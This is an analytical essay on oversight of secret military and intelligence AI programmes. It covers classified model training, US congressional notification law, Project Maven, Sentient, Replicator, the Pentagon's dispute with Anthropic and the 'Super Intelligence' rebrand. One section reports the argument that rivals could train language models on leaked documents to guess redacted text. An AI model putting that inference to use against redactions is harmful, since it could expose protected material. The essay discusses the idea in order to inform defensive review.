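Protecting the details of military AI is already expensive. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies put commercial models on classified networks, where the models can read secret files but do not learn from them. That year the Pentagon was also discussing whether to let companies train versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, a copy of a model would go into a data centre accredited for secret work, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff with a clearance would see the data only in rare cases. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified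 material such as commercial satellite pictures.

Training of this kind would put intelligence into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so the Pentagon would have to guard the weights as closely as the original reports. A user with access to only one compartment of secrets might also get a model to reveal material from another. Training a separate model for each compartment is the safest solution, but the government would then pay for similar training several times. All of these problems would arise even if the programme's existence were public.

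The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is cut off from outside networks, so staff had to physically carry the weights of an OpenAI model to it. They have to repeat this slow process for each new version. Isolating the computer protects the work but doesn't hide the laboratory's use of the model, because OpenAI had announced the partnership in January 2025.

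Hiding a frontier AI programme's existence would cause other problems, and staffing might be the worst. Few people know how to run a very large training project, and fewer can get a clearance. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers have the skills, 400 could be cleared and 100 of those would take a government job they knew was secret. If recruiters could not describe the work until a candidate had accepted, as with Whitley, perhaps half of the 100 would refuse, and the programme would lose 50 people only because it was hiding its existence. A researcher with offers from several companies has less reason to accept such a job from a stranger than Whitley did, as a serving officer with a house nearby.

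Clearances take time as well. In 2017 the Information Security Oversight Office reported that a backlog of investigations had left contractors unable to find cleared staff and raised fears that contracts would stop. The report is nearly a decade old and was not about AI researchers in particular, but the same delay would do more harm to a programme that had to hire quickly. Hires are also hard to hide. If thirty well-known researchers stopped publishing within a few months, their colleagues would notice, just as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing.

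An unacknowledged programme can't easily buy computing on the open market. It might have to order chips through a front company or build a data centre under some other description. Nobody could hide the building or its power lines, so the programme would have to maintain a cover story about them for years.

Secrecy also keeps potential users away, and that loss could outweigh all the others. A stealth squadron has one job, and only a few dozen commanders need to know about it, but analysts, planners and engineers across the government could use a capable AI model. Those who didn't know about it would keep working by hand or buy a weaker commercial system. Two agencies might unknowingly train models for the same purpose. A general-purpose model would lose most of its value this way, though a tool built for a single operation would lose little.

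### What rivals can infer from an acknowledged fact

Acknowledging a programme also carries a risk, since each confirmed fact can help a rival work out others. American officials have worried about this since the satellite debates of the 1970s. Language models may now make such inferences much easier.

*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024), published by the legal publication Lawfare, sets out the argument. Adam Klein once chaired the US government's privacy and civil liberties board and has usually argued for more openness. He points out that a language model works by predicting missing text, and that a redacted document is text with pieces missing. Rivals could also train a model on the many American secrets they have, including the documents Edward Snowden took from the NSA, files stolen by spies and hackers, and everything the government has released. The model might pick up habits that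 officials don't know they have, such as tending to use a certain adjective near mentions of a certain technology.

Blacking out text, the usual method of redaction, helps a rival guess what is hidden because it leaves the surrounding sentences in place and shows roughly how many characters are covered. If an agency later releases the same page with fewer redactions, the rival can check its earlier guesses and train a model on the answers. An agency can't take back a document it has released, so one that is safe today may not be safe from next year's models.

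Klein thinks a rival could benefit from a model's guesses even though most would be wrong. Suppose one lead in 500 is useful and an analyst can check ten a day. The analyst would take about 50 days to find a useful lead, but only about two days if a model first discarded the weakest leads so that one in 20 of those left was useful. Acknowledging a programme could improve those odds further by showing the rival which leads to examine.

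Klein reported no test of how often a model guesses redacted text correctly, though his warning is stronger now because models have improved a great deal since he wrote in August 2024. His argument also applies much more to long redacted documents than to a bare acknowledgement such as Howard's statement about the F-117, which gave readers very little text to work with.

Language models also make it harder to keep a programme's existence secret. Reporters connected the A-7s with the stealth aircraft only after three crashes. A rival could have a model compare job histories, property records, chip orders and electricity permits every day, whether or not the government had admitted anything. Such an easy search weakens the case for acknowledging details, but also the case for spending heavily to hide a large programme that the search would find anyway.

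Klein opposes large cuts in what agencies release, because he thinks the loss of public trust would be intolerable. He wants agencies to attack their own documents with language models before releasing them. He also recommends a Canadian practice in which oversight bodies replace a secret passage with a short description in square brackets, such as "[*specific activity*]", which hides the length of the original. Colby, the former director of central intelligence, proposed releasing what voters need for public decisions and withholding the technical detail. Klein doubts that this would last, because officials would treat every doubtful case as technical detail.

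### The same tools in the hands of reviewers

Language models can also help governments release more records. Human reviewers are already far behind. President Clinton's library holds 4 terabytes of digital records and President Obama's holds 250, and agencies are supposed to review such records for release after 25 years. In fiscal 2017, declassification accounted for about 0.5% of agencies' classification costs. The Information Security Oversight Office warned that spending so little was a false economy, because the government must keep guarding whatever it doesn't release.

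The State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and now uses them for most of its review of old diplomatic cables. By Klein's account, the models had reviewed more than 450,000 cables by August 2024, and the department finished those from 1998 in record time. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists AI-enabled declassification among the board's main subjects in 2025. A model that learns from past reviewers will also learn their excessive caution, so agencies may review records faster without releasing a larger share of them. Officials must still decide whether to acknowledge a current programme.

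On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the US deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which uses AI to help decide how highly information should be classified. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a small deployment is due within six months. If it works, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which officials make when they first rule that something is secret. In his memo, Feinberg blamed the present system for wrong classifications, trapping data in separate offices and eroding public trust. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper.

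Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both excessive and insufficient secrecy. But he warned that it could also spread mistakes faster, send secrets to allies with weaker security, and release individually harmless pieces of information that a rival could put together. One mistaken decision could be repeated many times. In 2017, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions, and staff applied existing ones about 49 million times, more than 800 times for each new decision. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the written guides that record original decisions and found that eight broke at least one rule.

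Unacknowledged programmes are a harder problem for a system like ACME. If the reference includes their rules, anyone who can search all of it can discover that the programmes exist. Without those rules, the system can't recognise clues to a programme's existence, so it may approve the release of a document that reveals it.

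## Who can oversee a programme that is not acknowledged

How well anyone can check an unacknowledged programme depends on who learns of it and what they can do with the knowledge. A government can hide a programme from the public and still tell legislators, auditors and judges about it. The Pentagon kept the F-117 secret from the public for years, but a few members of Congress knew about the aircraft and approved its funding. A government can also acknowledge a programme but mislead its overseers about the programme's progress.

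### Whom officials must tell

Congress passed the main rule on secret military programmes in December 1987, while the F-117 was still unacknowledged. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the Pentagon's special access programmes. Before one can start, the secretary of defence must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, along with the appropriators' defence subcommittees, and wait 30 days. The section also provides for two annual reports. One justifies each new programme and names existing programmes that do similar work, which should catch some duplication caused by secrecy. The other gives each programme's purpose, milestones, past spending and expected cost. The secretary must normally give the committees 14 days' notice before announcing anything classified about a programme, so Congress should hear of an official acknowledgement before the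 public does.

If including a detail in a report would harm national security, the secretary may withhold it from most of these legislators and give it only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee, at most twelve people. Programmes handled this way are called waived programmes. The waiver does not cover the 30-day notice, so the full committees should at least learn that a programme is starting, though the law does not specify how much the notice must reveal.

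The two annual reports may no longer be compulsory. A note printed with the section lists them as ending on 31 December 2021, under a 2016 law that removed old reporting duties. Even so, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, a reprint of a neighbouring section, neither the defence secretary nor the director of national intelligence may cut the committees off from classified programmes they had access to when the defence act for fiscal 2022 became law. The committees can also refuse to fund a programme that officials won't explain.

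Different rules apply if another part of the government runs the programme.

| Type of programme | Whom officials must tell | Smallest group they may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access programme | Defence committees | Up to twelve committee leaders, for waived details |
| Special access programme in most other departments | Party leaders, the committees responsible for the department, and each chamber's general oversight committee | The same people |
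| Sensitive programme outside the other rules, such as one in a White House office | Four party leaders in Congress | The same four |
| Intelligence agency's ordinary work | Both intelligence committees | No smaller group in law, but by custom sometimes the committees' four leaders |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Eight congressional leaders |

Under the rules for most other departments, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), waived details go to whole committees. In 2022 Congress added the rule for programmes that no other reporting law covers, including those set up at the president's direction. An office cannot spend money on such a programme until the head of the office has briefed the four party leaders in Congress. If a president ran a frontier AI programme from the White House, these four might be the only legislators with a legal right to hear about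 it.

For a covert action, the US president must approve the operation in writing and normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the four party leaders in Congress and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The other committee members must still get a general description, so they know the operation exists but not its details. Using an AI model in a secret operation might count as covert action, but training one would not, because training does not by itself influence events abroad.

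Even committees with broad access can miss part of a programme. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that barriers between military and intelligence special access programmes impeded its oversight of space. It asked for an annual briefing with no restrictions on what officials could discuss. Similarly, if the Pentagon and the NSA shared a frontier AI programme, each committee might see only one agency's part.

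### Auditors and watchdogs

Legislators rely on auditors to check what officials tell them. Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to both Congress and the agency's head. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining sensitive operations or intelligence matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

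The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and some of its staff can review special access programmes. Intelligence agencies have resisted the GAO for decades. A 2011 directive instructed them to cooperate but generally keeps the GAO away from intelligence collection, analysis and funding. The Senate committee's 2026 report endorsed the GAO's work on security clearances and ordered an audit of intelligence support for visa vetting, but neither subject would give auditors much access to a secret research programme.

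The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy, and it can work on classified subjects. According to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), the board finished a secret "deep dive" into the CIA shortly before it lost an earlier quorum.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members. In May a judge ruled that two of the dismissals were illegal, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. But by April 2026 the board had only one member. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the board can't open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff can continue work the board has already approved.

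Beth Williams, the only remaining member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. In 2026 the board published a report supporting Section 702, a major surveillance power. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, dismissed the report as the work of a Trump appointee (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Even a full board would have only a limited view of a frontier AI programme, because the board's mission concerns counterterrorism.

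### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain relies more heavily on a single committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some related work in other departments. It can generally examine a current operation only if the prime minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information. Ministers can withhold sensitive material, and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports.

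In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. More recently, officials did not tell it about a secret resettlement scheme, which the government began after the Ministry of Defence accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. In September 2023, before the scheme began, a court banned anyone from revealing the leak or the ban itself. The committee's chairman complained that it had not heard about the leak or the scheme until a judge lifted the ban in July 2025.

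American law gives officials fewer grounds than British law does for telling no legislator about a programme. But members of the British committee can discuss what they learn with eight colleagues and cleared staff, which an American party leader often cannot do.

### What overseers lose

In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's secret programme of warrantless surveillance. He then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not discuss the programme with his staff. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney", he wrote, and said he could not evaluate the programme without help. A legislator briefed alone on a frontier AI programme would have the same difficulty. If agency officials reported that a model had passed its safety tests, the legislator could not ask an outside researcher whether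 the tests were adequate.

Secrecy around the surveillance programme also weakened checks inside the government. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002, about ten months after it began. For a long time the Justice Department relied on one lawyer to judge whether the programme was legal. Five inspectors general later criticised this arrangement because nobody else in his office could check his work.

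Overseers also lose the use of open hearings. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the NSA's secret collection of telephone records but could not correct the answer in public, so a hearing meant to inform voters misled them.

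Congress sometimes learns from journalists what officials have hidden from it. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA's director not to tell Congress. Congress found out in November of that year, after a Lebanese magazine reported the dealings. A programme that outsiders have never heard of attracts fewer such reports, because a worried employee has to reveal that it exists before explaining what is wrong.

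Courts, too, depend on people knowing enough to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages. That June Edward Snowden leaked an order for telephone records, and the government confirmed that it was real. The ACLU could sue because it was a customer of the company named in the order. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the collection, which the intelligence committees had known about for years, was illegal.

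### Congress and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of Congress paying for a programme most members knew nothing about. Officials first used emergency funds, then put the funding in ordinary Army budget lines. By early 1944 the project needed more money than they could easily hide. On 18 February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, General George Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush told three House leaders about the bomb. Officials briefed four senators in June. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion.

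In 1943 a Senate committee came close to discovering the bomb project. Harry Truman was leading its inquiry into waste in military spending, and his investigators asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Stimson telephoned Truman that June and asked him to leave it alone, which he did. Truman did not get a full account of the bomb until he became president in April 1945. The following month, five members of the House appropriations committee visited the project's plants in Tennessee.

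The legislators who were told about the Manhattan Project kept the secret, and the project succeeded. But this shows only that a few leaders could authorise a programme discreetly. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues chose what to tell the legislators, who had no experts of their own to question the cost or the schedule. The legislators also had a strong reason to agree, because the country was at war and Germany might have been building a bomb too. A peacetime AI programme might last longer and need several rounds of funding. That would give a small group of legislators more chances to ask questions, but also more to understand.

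### Do officials speak more freely in private?

Defenders of closed oversight argue that it can go deeper than a public hearing. Witnesses can discuss failures without helping an enemy or making headlines, and members have less reason to perform for an audience. Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, gave some evidence for this in 2012, when she said that committee staff had held 28 monthly meetings on the CIA's drone strikes, at which they watched videos of attacks and questioned the intelligence behind them. An open hearing could not have examined an unacknowledged programme in such detail.

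However, her committee's conclusions were hard to test. In February 2013 Feinstein said that civilian deaths from the strikes had typically been in single digits each year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had already counted far more than that in Pakistan. The committee had better access to American records and the journalists could speak to witnesses, but nobody could compare the two sets of evidence.

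The CIA's secret prisons are stronger evidence against the argument, because the same committee dealt with them before and after acknowledgement. In 2002 the CIA briefed the committee's leaders on its interrogation methods. Other members learned of them only on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. The committee's staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In 2014 the committee reported that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information, so meeting in private had not made officials candid. The staff also did their most thorough work in secret after the programme became public, which shows that an acknowledged programme can still have closed oversight.

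A committee can also reach a sound judgement in private but have trouble acting on it. The Senate intelligence committee reportedly voted twice to end an expensive stealth satellite programme, but other committees kept it alive. In December 2004 four Democratic senators publicly objected to a programme they couldn't name, and newspapers worked out what it was. The director of national intelligence reportedly cancelled it in 2007. The senators' protest and the rising cost probably both contributed.

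In May 2026 Wyden tried to address activities that troubled him by amending the intelligence bill's classified annex, which sets out spending and has the force of law. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the filing deadline, and the committee backed Cotton by nine votes to eight. Wyden wrote that he had filed five days before the meeting, and that in more than 25 years on the committee he could not remember it refusing to consider such an amendment. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill. Outsiders can't tell whether the activities were as troubling as Wyden thought, or whether they involved AI.

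These cases overstate how often closed oversight fails, because a committee that fixes a secret programme can't say so publicly. But the failures all happened because legislators depended on the agency for their information and could not ask anyone else.

### The 2024 memorandum and its classified annex

In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, accompanied by a public framework of rules for agencies and a classified annex. The framework banned some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required extra care with others that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, notes that agencies had to weigh costs against benefits and get evaluations from an independent reviewer. The framework also gave them broad discretion to waive the safeguards.

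The public part of the memorandum said the annex dealt with other sensitive matters, including how to counter rivals' use of AI. The White House made the annex a shallow secret by disclosing that it existed and roughly what it covered.

It is unclear how much of the memorandum still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for it and told officials to review the resulting policies. Toh still considered its fate uncertain in December. Outsiders can compare agencies' public conduct with the framework, but they cannot tell whether anyone still follows the annex.

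### AI reports to Congress

Congress has since put some duties into law, which a president can't revoke. The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, includes that year's intelligence act. The Pentagon must now tell the defence committees when it waives its internal rules on autonomous weapons, why, and how long it expects the waiver to last. Intelligence agencies must track the performance, safety and lawfulness of their AI systems. Many of the other AI provisions order officials to write policies or set up committees (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), and legislators would have to ask for the results.

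The bills for fiscal 2027 would require more reporting.

| Bill | What officials would have to do | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence bill, section 702 | Review the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal force | Intelligence committees |
| Section 705 | Describe each novel use of AI before deploying it | Intelligence committees |
| Sections 707 and 708 | Research whether AI could cause accidental escalation, and how rivals' AI might interact with American systems | Intelligence committees |
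| Section 709 | Assess the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before granting a licence | The president and the intelligence committees |
| Section 710 | Evaluate whether the process for handling security flaws works for AI | Congress |
| House defence bill | Track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon | The Pentagon's new reporting programme |

Section 705 would strengthen oversight of an unacknowledged programme the most, because the committees would hear about a new use before it began. It might not help while a model was still in training, since the duty to inform them depends on deployment.

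The Senate committee's report requires only the export assessments to be unclassified, and even they may have a classified annex. An unclassified report is not necessarily public. The committee ordered officials to publish the unclassified part of a separate report on foreign cybercriminals, but it gave no such order for the export assessments. The AI reports most relevant to secret programmes would therefore go to legislators, who might not be able to discuss them. Senators have separately asked about access to frontier models.

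None of the 2027 provisions was law by early October 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate had failed, in a 50–46 vote, to begin debating its own version. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) says the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Such penalties can give an agency more reason to report on time, but only if Congress knows what to ask for.

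### The exemption for national security

Critics argue that the rules are weakest where AI can do the most harm. Before the 2024 memorandum came out, the legal publication Just Security objected that Biden's policy required transparency for AI used in areas such as housing and hiring but exempted national security systems. The exemption could cover decisions about whom to watch, whom to search at an airport and whom to kill. One of Just Security's examples was an FBI system that used AI to score tips from the public, although the FBI's published privacy assessment of the system did not mention AI.

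EFF, a digital rights group, worried that the memorandum would combine the secrecy of intelligence agencies with that of private companies. Agencies might classify a model's training data and try to make the developer keep how the model works secret.

Just Security proposed that agencies list their national security AI systems, review the lists for declassification and publish annual reports. It accepted that some operational details should stay secret. As a precedent, it cited the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The government must review the court's significant opinions for release, and has published many with passages blacked out. The precedent works well for general rules and legal opinions, but it is less helpful when a system's existence is secret, because even a heavily redacted list entry could reveal that the system exists.

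A government could still include an unacknowledged system on a complete list for cleared overseers and publish only the number of entries. But a list of systems in use would probably miss a frontier model that an agency was still training. Until the agency used the model, Congress would have to find it through the budget and the rules on special access programmes.

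## What governments have said about their military and intelligence AI

Legislators may learn about a military AI system from a classified report, but everyone else depends on official statements and leaks. Officials have confirmed some parts of these systems and kept others secret, as they have with satellites.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, signed an unclassified memo setting up Project Maven, which would use machine learning to find objects in drone video. The Pentagon's news service described the project that July, although nobody had forced the Pentagon to confirm its existence or purpose. The project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

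The Pentagon would not name Maven's contractors. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported that Google was one of them, after employees had discussed the work on an internal mailing list. Google confirmed its role and said that its software flagged images for people to review. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. In an email that the *New York Times* obtained, a senior Google scientist had urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the Maven deal.

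The Intercept asked the Pentagon for records about the project. Officials said they had found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. They confirmed that the records existed by giving a page count, so this was an ordinary denial of a request rather than a refusal to confirm or deny.

The military later confirmed that it had used Maven in combat. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the software had helped to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Bloomberg also reported figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and below 30% for Maven in snow. Officials rarely connect a named AI programme with a particular operation, and even more rarely release such unflattering performance figures.

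The software has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a command system built by the data company Palantir that helps users identify targets and weigh their options. Officials talk about it readily. In a September 2026 speech reported in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon's AI chief listed its newer uses, including logistics and budgeting, and said the recent war with Iran had shown the need for better information on munitions stocks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which he ran, described on its public website a plan with the Pacific command to deploy "initial targeting agents" within a year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published accuracy figures for the current system.

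### Sentient and Replicator

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) has said far less about Sentient, its system for analysing satellite data and helping to direct satellites. The office asked for white papers on the idea in 2010, and officials mentioned the programme briefly at a congressional hearing in 2016. In 2019 the journalist Sarah Scoles pieced together an account for The Verge from heavily redacted documents the office had released. An NRO spokeswoman told her that Sentient catalogues normal patterns, detects anomalies and helps to forecast what adversaries might do. The spokeswoman gave no examples and said the programme was classified.

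The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) has acknowledged that Sentient exists and described its general purpose, but has not disclosed its cost, performance or use. According to a 2018 presentation, the system would go live that year, but a spokeswoman said in 2019 that it was still in development. Outsiders could not tell whether the project was late or the presentation was wrong.

The Pentagon announced a goal for Replicator that the public could check. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said the military would field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. She gave few details, and *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) called the funding uncertain. A public directive of 2012 requires officials to formally assess any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, but Bajak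 reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any such assessment was under way.

In May 2024 the Pentagon named the first weapon it had chosen, an exploding drone called the Switchblade 600, and said that other choices remained classified. By the deadline in August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds of vehicles, not thousands. Hicks had disclosed the programme selectively, telling China roughly how many vehicles to expect but not what they would do. Her announcement also let Americans see that the programme had missed its target, which would not have been possible with Sentient.

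### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The following month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's software. When The Indian Express' *AI in warfare* (2026) relayed the story, neither government nor company officials had publicly confirmed it, and Reuters could not verify it. The report did not establish whether Claude had played a small role, such as summarising documents for an analyst, or a much larger one, such as helping to plan the raid.

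The government soon acknowledged more about Claude because it wanted to stop using the model. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. On 3 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Because Hegseth heads the department, his finding officially acknowledged that its systems contained Claude.

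Anthropic sued in two courts, and the cases revealed a little more. In April the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges named no operation in that passage, and their words would not count as the Pentagon's own acknowledgement. The other court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, made the government file the record behind its decisions and called that record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

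The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September, but the lawsuits did not settle what happened over Venezuela. The conservative news site RedState reported in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that relations broke down when the company voiced worries about how the military had used Claude in a sensitive foreign operation. Anthropic filed the press reports that identified the operation as Maduro's capture. But in February a company spokesman had denied that Anthropic objected to the operation, according to *Trump i Pentagon ogorčeni* in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, which cited Axios. Both accounts could be true, since a company can voice worries about an operation without objecting to it.

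Officials said more about the war with Iran, but only in general terms. A Fox News caption in April said the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, with humans making the final decisions, but the caption did not name a product. Press reports had already said that Claude was among the tools. In October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven and had since moved to other models. Prensa Libre carried the story as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

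The statement about Iran assured the public that humans made the final decisions, but outsiders could not check this. They would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how long reviewers had to consider each one, and how often they rejected the software's advice.

### Named companies on secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. It named the companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It also named the two types of network, one for secret data and one for more sensitive material. Its release described the purpose as "lawful operational use" and listed general benefits, such as helping troops to make decisions. The release did not mention prices, particular operations or training models on classified data.

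The Pentagon had disclosed more about money a year earlier, when it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It was also unclear in May whether all eight companies' systems were ready to run. Officials did not answer DefenseScoop's questions for *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The release said the department "has entered into agreements" with all eight, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising the details.

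Some newspapers made claims about the agreements that were not in the Pentagon's release. The Saudi newspaper Okaz said the agreements would help the military plan operations and aim weapons more precisely. That may well be true, but a reader could easily take it for an official admission.

The Pentagon probably wanted publicity because of its dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC on the same day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Naming eight suppliers showed Anthropic, and anyone following the lawsuits, that the Pentagon could manage without Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the phrase "lawful operational use" also addressed public worries raised by the dispute.

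In the spring Axios reported, citing sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's advanced model Claude Mythos Preview despite the ban. Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) adds that use of the model was said to be spreading within the department. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the NSA, the Pentagon and Anthropic did not immediately reply to questions sent outside office hours.

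The NSA's silence is weak evidence. Missing a reporter's deadline is different from refusing to confirm or deny a story, and the agency may have had nobody on duty. If the report was right, though, the NSA had reason to stay quiet, because confirming it would have shown rivals which model its staff used and embarrassed a department that was telling a court that Anthropic's products were a risk.

### "Super intelligence"

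On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced no new capability. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. It would therefore cover software that predicts when an aircraft needs maintenance.

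On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office carried on with the same programmes. Marine Corps guidance quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* also says that the name covers the same technologies and that the rules for using them have not changed. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said it would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" and had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so a reader who knows only that meaning and has not read the renaming order could mistake his remarks for official acknowledgement of a secret breakthrough.

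Foreign intelligence services will presumably read the order, so they are less likely to be fooled than voters or a journalist working from a translated quotation. But the new term creates a lasting problem for everyone, because if the United States built a system far more capable than people and wanted to acknowledge it, officials would have already applied the obvious word to chatbots and maintenance software. The change also makes records harder to find. Older documents keep the old term, so a request for files about military AI may now miss some unless it includes both terms.

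While the office was adopting its new name, it told the public less about who worked there. In mid-September CDAO still named nine officials on its website, including Colonel Molly Solsbury, the director of the Maven Smart System. By late November the page listed only Stanley and his deputy. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven or describe the office's other senior posts. An anonymous source told her that Solsbury, whom the Pentagon had appointed only that summer, had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

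Vacancies and a redesigned website could explain the shorter list, but not why a spokesperson would decline to say who was in charge, or that nobody was. There is a partial precedent from the 1970s, when the Pentagon confirmed the NRO's existence for some years and then apparently stopped. But Maven's existence, purpose and main supplier remain public, so withholding its director's name does little to hide the programme from a rival. It mostly affects people who need to know whom to hold responsible. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

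### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has spoken more openly than most about AI that recommends targets, at least when it was proud of the results. After the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, Israeli officers told the *Jerusalem Post* about several AI systems, including one called Gospel. The army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in June 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a newspaper interview that a machine had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

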